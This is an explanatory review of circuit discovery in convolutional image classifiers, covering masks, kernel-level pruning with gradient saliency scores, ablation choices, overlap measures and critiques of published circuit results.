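# Circuit discovery in convolutional image classifiers: masks, pruning and how far circuits generalise

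## Circuits, masks and pruning in a convolutional classifier

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a trained neural network that produces one of its behaviours. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that explains networks by their internal workings. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises crocodiles, where the circuit might consist of the internal detectors for scales, sharp teeth and long snouts, plus the connections between them. Researchers want to use such circuits to debug classifiers, check whether they rely on the wrong cue, and edit one behaviour without changing the others.

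Most of the work on images concerns convolutional classifiers, which turn pixels into one score per class through a stack of layers. For example, the small network in *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) takes a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer turns these into 64 grids of 16 by 16, the second into 128 grids of 8 by 8, and the third into 256 grids of 4 by 4. A final step computes ten weighted sums of the resulting 4,096 numbers, one score each for airplane, cat, ship and so on, and the class with the highest score is the network's output.

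Each of these grids is a channel, also called an output map or activation map. A high number at some position means that the pattern the channel responds to is present there. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write output map $j$ of layer $l$ as

$$A^{l}_{j} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} w^{l}_{j,i} * A^{l-1}_{i} + b^{l}_{j}$$

where $C$ is the number of input maps, $w^{l}_{j,i}$ is the kernel that links input map $i$ to output map $j$, and $b^{l}_{j}$ is a constant called the bias. A kernel is a small grid of weights, often three by three. The star stands for convolution: the kernel slides across the input map, and at each position the layer multiplies the kernel's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. All the kernels that feed one output map together make a filter. After the sum, the network typically sets negative values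 to zero, a step known as ReLU.

Because the formula is a sum, every input map makes its own separate contribution to the output map, and a researcher can delete one contribution without touching the others. A mask does this. It is a list of ones and zeros, one for each part of the network, and multiplying a part by its entry either keeps it as it was or removes it. What goes missing depends on the kind of part. In the second layer of the example network, which has 64 input maps and 128 output maps:

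| Part | How many in the layer | What a zero in the mask removes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 73,728 | One number in one three-by-three kernel |
| Kernel | 8,192 | One term of the sum: the contribution of one input map to one output map |
| Filter | 128 | All 64 terms for one output map, which leaves only the constant bias |
| Channel | 128 | The whole output map, bias included, so that 256 kernels in the next layer have nothing to read |

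Masks of different kinds are not interchangeable, even when they keep the same number of weights. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a paper on shrinking network-intrusion detectors for small devices, shows this with hand-built masks that kept a fixed number of first-layer weights, 38 or 96, but spread them over more or fewer channels. The number of live channels varied threefold, and the damage to the detector varied with it. A circuit that keeps 5% of the weights is therefore quite different from one that keeps 5% of the channels, and comparing their sizes means little.

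### The car detector

Researchers found circuits by hand before they used algorithms to search for them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is what an individual channel or a combination of channels responds to. One of their examples is a channel that detects cars in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of the kernel and for wheels at the bottom, matching their positions on a car.

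*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team discovered the car circuit. The team used feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate one channel as strongly as possible, to identify the car channel, number 447 in its layer. They then found the channels in the previous layer, mixed4b, with the largest weights into channel 447. The top three, numbers 237, 373 and 491, responded to wheels, windows and car bodies. The whole circuit consists of four channels and three kernels in two adjacent layers.

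This account of the circuit can be tested because, as Olah and colleagues point out, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They also found that InceptionV1 has no single car channel in the layer after mixed4c. The car signal is spread over several channels that mostly respond to dogs, an arrangement they call superposition. Where superposition occurs, a part of the network has more than one function, so removing the parts that carry the car signal will also affect the network's response to dogs.

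Tracing circuits by hand takes a great deal of labour. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes the procedure as two "not at all easy" steps, which are to understand all the neurons correctly and then to understand the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* speaks of thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, and that was for one network. But labour is only half of the case for automation. Hamblin and colleagues raise an objection that more hours would not answer. Whoever draws the car circuit with three kernels ignores every other connection into the car channel, and the drawing gives no measure of how much of the channel's behaviour survives the simplification. The drawing also pushes the problem back by one layer, since nothing in it explains how the network detects a wheel. An automatic method can attach a number to the first problem and follow the connections back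 to the pixels for the second. (Rajaram and colleagues' own method recovers all four channels of the car circuit and adds others.)

### The search as an optimisation problem

Hamblin and colleagues turn the hunt for a circuit into a problem with a definite answer. Let $\theta$ be the parts of the trained network, $f$ the quantity whose computation one wants to isolate, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ a set of images. The task is to find the reduced network $\bar\theta$ that changes $f$ least:

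$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar\theta\|_0 \le k, \quad \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\}$$

The first constraint limits the circuit to $k$ parts. The second requires each part either to keep its trained value or to be set to zero, which rules out adjusting the remaining parts to compensate for the removed ones.

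There are too many possible circuits to try them all. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of one channel in the third layer of AlexNet, an older and fairly small ImageNet classifier. The channel has 12,864 kernels upstream of it, and there are about $4 \times 10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 of them. An efficient algorithm that always works is unlikely to exist. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a circuit of bounded size that reproduces the network's output is NP-complete even for a single input. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in time polynomial in the network's size. The paper also proves hardness for several kinds of approximation, so settling for a circuit close to the smallest does not help.

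The proofs by Adolfi and colleagues concern multilayer perceptrons, but the worst-case results also apply to convolutional networks, because a multilayer perceptron is equivalent to a convolutional network applied to a single-pixel image. The researchers acknowledge that real trained networks could be easier than the worst case, but think the experimental evidence so far is against this. Most circuit discovery methods are heuristics and don't guarantee that the circuit they find is the smallest.

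The vocabulary of pruning comes from engineering, where people prune networks to make them run faster or fit on a cheaper chip. Engineers typically remove entire filters, because removing scattered parts of a filter brings little benefit on ordinary hardware. They then retrain what is left and check accuracy across all classes. Hamblin and colleagues instead remove individual kernels, because kernels are the lines in a circuit diagram. They do not retrain, because a retrained subnetwork may have learnt something that the original never did. They also care about one quantity $f$ rather than the overall error, so a good circuit for cars can be useless for everything else.

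Researchers want circuits that a person can understand, and they use small size as a proxy. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is a common convention to treat smaller circuits as more interpretable. The convention is reasonable for a diagram of 13 kernels but less obviously right for thousands of parts. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that it failed for a vision transformer, an image network of a different design, where pruning made the weights more modular but not the computation.

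### Units, classes and concepts

Everything in the optimisation problem hangs on the choice of $f$ and of the images. Three choices are common.

Hamblin and colleagues take $f$ to be the activation of one channel inside the network. This choice is the closest to the car detector, and it makes the question precise because running the full network on any image gives the correct value of $f$. The drawback is that we then have to say what the channel represents.

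Anani and colleagues collect images that share a class label, call these the concept dataset, and treat a discovery method as a function that maps this dataset to a mask. The circuit's meaning comes from the label, and success is usually measured by whether the reduced network still predicts that label.

A concept need not be one of the network's output classes. Rajaram and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 on their CatFish dataset, whose images each combine objects from two ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. The output classes are combinations like "tabby-pajama", so there is no output for "tabby" alone, but a network could well use an internal tabby detector for every combination that includes a tabby. To look for this detector, they took 25 images of tabbies and searched for the channels that pass the relevant signal from layer to layer. The full network has no single number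 for such a concept that the circuit has to match, so evidence that the circuit is right has to come from the effects of removing it.

### Simple baselines

A discovery method earns its complexity only if it beats something crude, and the same three crude rules turn up again and again.

When parts are kept or removed at random, the selection must have the same number of parts in each layer as the circuit, because a layer left with only two channels fails regardless of which two remain. *Sparse but Not Simpler* ensures this by shuffling each mask within its own location in the network, which keeps the number of active parts there unchanged.

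The car circuit was found by selecting the largest weights, a method that needs no images. Hamblin and colleagues apply it with the sensible restriction that a kernel with no path to the target scores zero. Even then, a large weight may matter for a different output instead, and a chain of large weights may include a small one that blocks the signal.

The remaining rule keeps the channels with the largest activations on the example images. However, a channel can be very active and barely affect the answer. Rajaram and colleagues found such channels when they compared this rule with their own method. The rule is still a much stronger baseline than choosing channels at random, and some papers use it as their main method. *EXP-CAM* (2025) builds its circuits by ranking the channels of each convolutional block by activation and keeping the top $k$. Anani and colleagues use mean activation as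 one of three ways to score channels.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Three tests help determine whether a circuit found by a search is responsible for a behaviour. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the rest of the network is removed, and necessary if removing only the circuit eliminates the behaviour. It is specific if it does not produce the behaviour on inputs that should not cause it, and if removing it leaves other behaviours intact.

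An invented network with three channels shows how much these can differ. Channel $a$ responds to cat features, $d$ to dog features, and $s$ to something that cats and dogs share, such as fur. The cat score is $a + s$ and the dog score is $d + s$. Each of the last three columns lists the cat score, the dog score and the answer, in that order.

| Image | $a$ | $d$ | $s$ | Full network | Only $a$ kept | Only $a$ removed |
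|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cat | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5, 3: cat | 3, 0: cat | 2, 3: dog |
| Hard cat | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3, 4: dog | 1, 0: cat | 2, 4: dog |
| Dog | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3, 6: dog | 1, 0: cat | 2, 6: dog |

The full network classifies one of the two cats correctly. Channel $a$ alone classifies both correctly, so this circuit is more accurate on cats than the full network. It also passes the necessity test, because removing $a$ reduces accuracy on cats from 50% to zero without reducing accuracy on the dog. Only running the circuit on the dog exposes the problem. The circuit outputs "cat" for the dog, and for any other image on which $a$ is above zero, because the channels that contribute to the dog score have been removed.

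The full network classifies the hard cat as a dog, and a circuit that computes what the network computes should make the same mistake. Channel $a$ classifies it as a cat, which improves accuracy on cats but differs from the network's output. Channel $a$ agrees with the network on one of the three images.

A better circuit keeps $a$ and $d$ and drops $s$. This lowers both scores by 2 on every image, so the classifications don't change. But an optimiser would find this circuit only with the right target. If $f$ is the cat score and $k$ is 2, the best choice is $a$ and $s$, which reproduces the cat score with zero error but classifies the dog as a cat (3 against 2). A circuit can therefore solve the optimisation problem perfectly and still fail to reproduce the classification it was meant to explain, because classification depends on the difference between the scores and $f$ was only one of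 them.

Something close to channel $a$ appears in *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, the federated learning paper whose small network served as the example above. In federated learning, several clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the weights. With ten clients whose data were heavily skewed towards different classes, the averaged network scored 43% over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 0% on cats. The cat circuit extracted from this network, 41 of 448 channels, scored 100% on cats. The paper takes this as evidence that the network retains a working cat circuit but fails to route images through it.

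The sufficiency and necessity scores do not show whether the circuit's 41 channels can tell cats from dogs. Both scores count only images of the target class, so a circuit that answered "cat" to every image would also get 100%. The necessity score is uninformative for cats because accuracy was 0% both before and after the circuit was removed. The paper has better evidence for the weaker claim that much of the information about class survived the averaging, since a simple linear classifier trained on the network's frozen last-layer features reached 65% accuracy over all ten classes. Circuits that beat the full network on their own class are common in the literature on class circuits, and the same doubt applies to them whenever results for the other classes are not reported.

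Researchers can test a circuit for specificity or make specificity part of the search. Rajaram and colleagues remove the tabby circuit from the CatFish network and check whether accuracy drops only for class combinations that include a tabby. *Sparse but Not Simpler* trains the mask for specificity. It compares the score of class $c$ with the highest score among all other classes and penalises errors about whether the image belongs to $c$. Under that objective, channel $a$'s response to the dog would increase the penalty.

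Redundancy complicates tests of necessity. If two groups of channels can each do the job, removing one changes little, even though the network may normally use it. With the bird circuit removed, the federated network still classified 28% of birds correctly, down from 82%. Adolfi and colleagues account for redundancy with a stricter definition, under which a set of units is necessary if every sufficient circuit in the network contains at least one of them. This definition is better but nearly unusable, because checking it requires knowing all the sufficient circuits.

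The names of these tests vary from paper to paper. For example, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) uses "fidelity" for agreement between the circuit and the full model, and "completeness" for the requirement that the model perform poorly once the circuit is removed.

### What takes the place of a removed part

So far, removing a part has meant setting it to zero. This is called zero ablation, and it is one of several options. Hadad and colleagues write the output of a circuit $C$ on an image $x$ as $f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha)$, where $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit and $\alpha$ is the list of fixed values put there. The circuit's output is defined only once $\alpha$ is chosen. Mean ablation sets each outside part to its average over a set of images. Later layers then receive input from those parts at roughly its usual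 level, but that input carries no information about the current image.

The choice of replacement value can reverse the conclusion about a circuit. Suppose we again keep only $a$ in the three-channel network, but replace $d$ and $s$ with their averages over the three images, about 2.3 and 2. The cat score is now $a + 2$ and the dog score is always 4.3. The easy cat scores 5 and is classified as a cat, while the hard cat and the dog score 3 and are classified as dogs. All three answers match the full network's. With zeros, keeping only $a$ made the network answer "cat" for every image; with averages, $a$ seems to account faithfully for the whole classifier. The average of $d$ now acts as the threshold for $a$, and whether that threshold is part of the circuit depends on how we define a circuit.

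The standard objection to replacing a channel's activations with zero is that zero is arbitrary. A channel that normally hovers around 5 may never be zero on any real image, so later layers receive input unlike anything in training. Using the mean is a milder case of the same problem, because the channels may never all be at their means at once, and the result depends on which images were averaged. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that both methods shift activations away from normal operation, so the resulting circuit may reflect compensation for the damage instead of the usual mechanism. For language models, it proposes using activations from a slightly altered input, such as a sentence with one pronoun swapped. Photographs can rarely be edited so cleanly, and zero remains common in work on image classifiers.

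### Comparing two circuits

Many of the questions about circuits require a measure of how similar two of them are. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the number of parts that both circuits contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

$$\text{IoU}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of two circuits runs from 0 when they have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical. The circuits $\{a, d\}$ and $\{a, s\}$ share one channel out of three, so their IoU is one third. Some papers pool all layers and report a single IoU. Others compute the IoU for each layer and may then average over layers, which gives a layer of 64 channels the same weight as one of 256.

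An IoU is hard to interpret without the sizes of the circuits. Two random selections that each keep a share $p$ of the parts have an expected IoU of about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.05 at 10%, 0.33 at 50% and 0.82 at 90%, so two large circuits can overlap heavily by chance. A low IoU can also mislead, because a network with near-duplicate channels may yield two circuits that share few parts but compute much the same thing.

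## Scoring the parts of a network and pruning the low scorers

The quickest way to find a circuit is to turn the search into a ranking. Hamblin and colleagues give every kernel a saliency score, which is a cheap estimate of how much the target would change if that kernel alone went missing. They then keep the $k$ kernels with the highest scores. In effect they swap their original problem, which was to minimise the change in $f$, for an easier one:

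$$\max_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\bar\theta} S(\theta_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar\theta\|_0 \le k$$

Finding the $k$ kernels with the largest total score needs no search, because they are the $k$ kernels with the highest individual scores. But the effects of removing kernels are not additive, so removing two kernels together may matter a great deal even if removing either one alone matters little.

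For a channel inside the network, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the channel. It outputs a whole map for each image, and a gradient needs a single number to start from, so $f$ is the sum of the absolute values in the map.
2. Run an image through the network, then work backwards from $f$ to get its gradient with respect to everything upstream.
3. Score each upstream kernel on that image, and add up its scores over all the images.
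4. Keep the top $k$ kernels and set the rest to zero, without retraining.

### The scores

The direct way to measure the importance of a part, such as a kernel, is to remove it and observe the effect. Doing this for each of $m$ parts takes $m+1$ forward passes over the images (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018, *SNIP*), and $m$ is usually in the millions when the parts are single weights. A gradient estimates the importance of every part from one forward and one backward pass.

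ActGrad is a gradient score from Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, who wanted to remove whole channels from classifiers to make them faster. Hamblin and colleagues apply it to kernels. Let $a_{h,w}$ be one value in the map that a kernel produces, before the layer adds the other kernels' maps to it. Setting this value to zero changes it by $-a_{h,w}$. If $f$ responded in a straight line, it would change by that amount times the slope $\partial f/\partial a_{h,w}$. ActGrad averages the size of this estimate over the kernel's map, which has $H$ rows and $W$ columns:

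$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left| a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|$$

SNIP works on the weights instead. Lee and colleagues multiply each weight $w$ by a mask entry $c$ and treat $c$ as a dial that can move smoothly away from 1, where a real mask has only an on-off switch. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $c$, taken at $c=1$, is $w\,\partial f/\partial w$. Averaging its size over the $K \times K$ weights of a kernel gives the score, and leaving out the gradient gives the magnitude baseline:

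$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K^2}\left| w_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} \right| \qquad\qquad S_{\text{magnitude}} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K^2}\left| w_i \right|$$

ActGrad and SNIP are closely related. A kernel's map is a weighted sum of its inputs, so adding up $a\,\partial f/\partial a$ over the map gives the same total as adding up $w\,\partial f/\partial w$ over the weights. The scores differ only because each takes absolute values before adding, and because ActGrad divides by the size of the map and SNIP by the size of the kernel.

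Both scores should work better than weight size when a signal passes through several weights in sequence. Suppose the target reads a channel through a weight of 0.1, and that channel reads the image through a weight of 5. With an input of 1, the target receives 0.5. Ranking by size keeps the 5 and drops the 0.1, so the weight that remains no longer affects the target. SNIP scores the first weight $5 \times 0.1$ and the second $0.1 \times 5$. Because these scores are equal, pruning tends to keep or remove both weights together.

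These scores all ignore the direction of an effect, so a kernel that lowers the target by 2 ranks level with one that raises it by 2. Molchanov and colleagues found some evidence for this choice, at least when the target is the network's loss (its training error). They took VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier that they had fine-tuned to recognise birds, measured how removing each channel actually changed the loss, and then pruned in order of that effect. Accuracy held up better when they started with the channels whose removal changed the loss least, in either direction, than when they started with those whose removal reduced it. The second order made the network unstable, even though each removal looked like an improvement on its own.

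They also checked how well the quick-to-compute scores reproduce the true ranking of channels within a layer, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On an AlexNet fine-tuned for birds, their gradient score reached 0.81, mean activation 0.57 and weight size 0.36. On an AlexNet still doing ImageNet, the gradient score and weight size were nearly tied, at 0.58 and 0.57, and mean activation reached only 0.09. So weight size can be a decent guide to what matters for the task the network was originally trained on. It should be a worse guide to what matters for a single channel, since many of the large weights in earlier layers serve other channels.

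### Scoring again after each round

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to an intact network, so it can misjudge which kernels matter when 99% of them are cut. Suppose a channel computes $\max(0,\, p - q)$, where $p = 4$ and $q = 5$ are the contributions of two kernels. The channel outputs 0, and a small change to either contribution leaves it at 0, so both gradients are zero and both kernels score zero. But removing the kernel that produces $q$ raises the output to 4. Removing the kernel that produces $p$ would then lower the output by 4, even though that kernel scored zero.

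de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Skeletonization*, ran into this with networks that they pruned before training. Once they removed more than about 95% of the weights, SNIP often left networks that trained worse than randomly pruned ones. Their remedy, FORCE, scores each part by its importance in the pruned network:

$$S_{\text{FORCE}}(\theta_j) = \left| \theta_j\,\frac{\partial f(\bar\theta)}{\partial \bar\theta_j} \right|$$

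This is circular, because one needs the circuit $\bar\theta$ to compute the scores that choose it. FORCE gets around the problem by pruning in $T$ rounds and recomputing the gradients in each. Starting from $m$ parts, round $t$ leaves

$$k_t = m^{\,1-t/T}\;k^{\,t/T}$$

parts, so every round keeps the same fraction of what the round before it kept. Going from 12,864 kernels to 13 in ten rounds, for example, means roughly halving the circuit each time. Each round is then a smaller step, over which the gradients have less chance to go stale.

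FORCE also lets pruned parts return. It sets a pruned weight to zero but keeps computing its gradient, and the score multiplies that gradient by the weight's original value. A kernel pruned in the second round can therefore return in the fifth. De Jorge and colleagues also tested Iterative SNIP, a version in which removal is final, and found that FORCE did better more often than not.

It is less clear whether any of this helps with circuits. Hamblin and colleagues note that FORCE aims for a network with high sensitivity, which is useful for training, whereas a circuit should leave $f$ unchanged. Each round also estimates the change in $f$ from the previous pruned network rather than the original, so errors can build up and the circuit can drift away from the feature.

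### Four networks compared

They tested this on four ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. In each, they drew 60 filters at random from all but the first two convolutional layers, because they wanted circuits with some depth. They scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class, and extracted circuits of 13 sizes, from 99% down to 0.1% of the relevant kernels, meaning those with some path to the target. They measured success by the absolute value of the correlation between the target channel's original activations and the circuit's activations on the same 2,000 images.

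ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead at some sizes, and all three beat the magnitude baseline. The near-tie between ActGrad and SNIP is expected because their formulas are so similar. It is more surprising that FORCE did no better, since it needs ten times as many passes and its advantage should have appeared at the smallest sizes. These results are consistent with the concern about drift but do not establish it.

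Results from a fifth network strengthen the case against weight size. Hamblin and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet with a penalty that pushes entire kernels and filters towards zero, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. Large weights should be most likely to pick out the right kernels in a network like this, which has already shed its unneeded ones, but the gradient scores still did better.

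The comparison reports the median over 60 filters, which can hide a wide spread, so the researchers also cut ActGrad circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the penalised version, every feature kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of its relevant kernels remained. The penalty had already shrunk between 37% and 46% of the kernels in those layers to almost nothing, which makes this result less impressive. Once a fifth or fewer of the kernels remained, some features deteriorated quickly, while a few were preserved even at 0.1%.

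Circuits rarely survive at 0.1% of the kernels because ranking kernels doesn't ensure that the chosen ones connect, and a very small circuit may have no unbroken path from the image to the target. In the penalised AlexNet, 6% of circuits had no such path at 1% of the kernels, 30% at 0.5%, and 81% at 0.1%. Hamblin and colleagues gave these circuits a correlation of zero. Connected circuits can also contain dead ends, and deleting those makes the circuit smaller without changing what it computes.

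Another weakness is that a single ranking over the whole network favours any layer whose scores are systematically higher. When 10% of kernels were kept, raw ActGrad scores retained nearly all of AlexNet's first layer. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each layer reduced this to between 35% and 60%, and the resulting circuits preserved some features better and others worse. Molchanov and colleagues had found a much clearer benefit when pruning whole channels. On their bird-trained VGG-16, rescaling by layer raised the network-wide rank correlation of the gradient score from 0.14 to 0.73. Nobody seems to have a rule for telling when a layer's high scores reflect real importance and when they are an artefact of how gradients grow or shrink during backpropagation.

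### Thirteen kernels

The most striking example is conv3:56, the 56th filter of AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Hamblin and colleagues kept only 13 of its 12,864 upstream kernels, or 0.1%, and the circuit's activations still correlated strongly with the original ones. The circuit is small enough to draw in full in one diagram. Each node is a filter and each line is a kernel, drawn thicker for a higher ActGrad score and coloured by the average sign of its weights. Unlike the hand-drawn car circuit, the diagram goes all the way back to the pixels.

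The researchers follow the thickest lines and conclude that the channel checks for a magenta dot in the middle right of the image patch it receives. The usual feature visualisation of conv3:56 had suggested something far more complicated. Either that visualisation was misleading, or the circuit is missing the complicated part. The pictures inside the diagram don't show which is true, because the researchers generated them from the circuit, not the full network. The strong correlation over 2,000 photographs supports the simpler interpretation, at least for ordinary images.

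But correlation compares only the pattern of activations across images, meaning which are high and which are low, and ignores their scale and level. Suppose a channel outputs 2, 4 and 10 on three images and its circuit outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The correlation is 1. Suppose also that a channel in the next layer responds only if this input exceeds 3. It responds to two of the images in the full network, but to none when the circuit replaces the original channel. A circuit that output $-2$, $-4$ and $-10$ would also score 1, because the measure takes the absolute value of the correlation.

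Hamblin and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that the original activations are trivial to recover from the circuit's. A researcher can do this by fitting a line, but the rest of the network would receive the circuit's activations uncorrected. In their own statement of the problem, Hamblin and colleagues aim for small absolute differences, and they use absolute differences, divided by the mean original activation, when they prune subcircuits for a few chosen images. So the comparison of the four networks shows that small circuits often preserve what a feature responds to. It does not show whether the circuits could replace the feature, or whether the methods would rank in the same order on the stricter measure.

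### Tracing a concept between layers

Hamblin and colleagues need a target before they can score anything. Rajaram and colleagues start from a set of images alone, using an algorithm called Cross-Layer Attribution. It scores pairs of channels in successive layers. For channel $m$ in one layer and channel $n$ in the next,

$$\text{attr}(m,n) = \underset{\text{images}}{\text{mean}}\ \left[\, |a_m|\cdot\frac{\partial \|A_n\|_2}{\partial a_m} \right]$$

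where $a_m$ is the activation of channel $m$ and $\|A_n\|_2$ is the overall size of channel $n$'s map (the square root of the sum of its squared values). This is activation times gradient again, with the next layer in the role of the target. A channel scores high only if it is active on the images and the next layer reacts to it, which weeds out the active but uninfluential channels that a ranking by activation would keep.

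With the scores in hand, the algorithm picks $k$ channels in every layer:

1. In the first layer, take the $k$ channels with the largest total attribution to the whole of the next layer.
2. In each later layer, take the $k$ channels that receive the most attribution from those already chosen in the layer before.
3. Sweep backwards, choosing each layer's $k$ channels afresh by their attribution to the chosen channels in the layer after.
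4. Sweep forwards, choosing afresh by attribution from the chosen channels in the layer before.
5. Repeat both sweeps until the circuit stops changing.

Step 1 rewards a channel's influence on everything in the next layer, including channels with no role in the concept. The sweeps correct this first guess, so that after a backward sweep only influence on the circuit counts. The sweeps may not end at the best circuit of its size, but where they end does not seem to depend much on $k$. When the researchers rebuilt circuits from scratch at steadily increasing sizes, the intersection over union between circuits of neighbouring sizes never fell below 0.85. For comparison, a circuit of 50 channels per layer contained entirely within one of 55 would score 0.91.

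Rajaram and colleagues tested the algorithm on the car circuit in InceptionV1. They ran it on three neighbouring layers with $k=5$, using 100 photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. The 15 channels it selected included all four from the hand-drawn circuit. Three of those four are in mixed4b, which has 512 channels, so five drawn at random would almost never include all three. The other 11 selected channels also responded to car features, judging by the images that activated them most.

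Agreement with a hand-drawn circuit doesn't show that the network needs the other 11, or even the original four, so the researchers tested this separately. They replaced the activations along every path in the circuit with those from a photograph of bananas, and measured how much the network's output probabilities changed on pictures of sports cars. The probabilities changed more than they did for circuits chosen by weight size, at random, or by attribution to the car classes at the output. This is good evidence that the circuit matters for recognising cars, but not that it is sufficient.

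The formula limits what such a circuit can contain in two ways. First, the algorithm has no target, so the concept is whatever the images have in common, which for photographs of cars tends to include roads. Second, the score keeps the sign of the gradient, so a channel that suppresses the next layer gets a negative score and ranks at the bottom. The circuit therefore consists of channels that excite one another, and leaves out any that help recognise a car by ruling out a boat.

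In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi find finer-grained circuits. Their method can start from a single image and return a circuit for each concept in it. From a photograph of a scoreboard it produced 17, including circuits for the sky behind the board, flags and a clock. Each circuit starts from a root, a channel whose activation on this image ranks in the top 1% across all images. The method sets the root to zero and keeps the channels in the next layer that weaken sharply, provided that they also share enough of their most activating images with the root. It then repeats the step from each channel it has kept. The first condition measures the effect of actually removing a channel instead of estimating it from gradients. The second is meant to exclude channels that depend strongly on the removed channel but respond to something unrelated.

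On four convolutional networks, removing all the channels in an image's circuits lowered the class score by 8.6 on average, from about 18. Removing the same number of channels at random lowered it by 2.35, and removing the same number from outside the circuits lowered it by 1.74. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are both faithful and complete, but this is too strong. Showing that the circuits can work alone would require removing all the outside channels, which is a much harder test. When they removed connections one at a time in order of importance, performance fell slightly faster for the single circuit of Rajaram and colleagues than for their own circuits. The finer method of Kwon and colleagues gives more detail about what is in the image, but its circuits affect the class score slightly less.

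### From one channel to a whole category

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) and *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025), both from the Harvard group behind ActGrad circuits, target the network's output and extract one circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. The parts are now individual connections, including those in the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where every unit receives every value from the previous layer.

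The score is still activation times gradient, averaged over images of the category, and four images were enough for a stable ranking. Andrade and Konkle describe it as an estimate of how much a connection contributes to the category's output, with no absolute value, and they prune from the lowest score upwards. If this description is taken literally, the connections that reduce the output score lowest and are pruned first.

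They also replaced correlation with a test that is sensitive to scale. Circuit substitution accuracy combines the pruned circuit's output for the category with the full network's other 999 outputs, then checks whether the network still picks the right category. In the three-channel example from the previous section, channel $a$ on its own misclassified the dog as a cat because nothing was left to produce a dog score. Under substitution, the dog score keeps its full value of 6, which exceeds the cat score of 1 from $a$. The test also allows a single constant to be added to the circuit's output to maximise accuracy. Here a constant of 2 would make up for the missing fur channel, and the circuit would match the full network on all three images.

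The sizes they report vary a good deal:

| Circuits | Connections | Accuracy relative to the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Andrade and colleagues, 2025, smallest to reach a set accuracy | 5.0% kept (median) | 85% |
| Andrade and colleagues, 2025, at peak accuracy | 13.3% kept (median) | 188% (median) |
| Andrade and Konkle, 2025 | "sparsity" of 45.3% (average) | 90.9% |

Andrade and Konkle don't define sparsity, which could mean the share kept or the share removed. Either way, their circuits are several times larger than the 5% circuits, for a similar loss of accuracy in the same network. They pruned the fully connected layers first and then the convolutional layers, stopping each time accuracy fell below a threshold. The size of a category's circuit evidently depends on the pruning method as well as the category.

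The strangest result is that the typical circuit, with about a seventh of AlexNet's connections, did almost twice as well as the full network (188%). Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to resolve competition between pathways, and that pruning removes this inhibition from the category. That explanation fits a scoring method that prunes inhibitory connections first. Anani and colleagues (2026) also found that class circuits are most accurate at an intermediate size. Their base method for images is still to score the parts of each layer and keep the top share.

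The accuracy score's correction for false alarms may also contribute. Andrade and Konkle take the share of the category's images that the network gets right and subtract the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the category. They test on 30 images from each of 1,000 categories. A circuit that wrongly assigns 1% of the other images to the category loses only one percentage point, even though it has mislabelled about 300 images and the category itself has only 30. A circuit whose output is somewhat too high for all images can therefore score higher than the full network. If the 188% was calculated with the same formula, it is partly a result of assigning too many images to the category.

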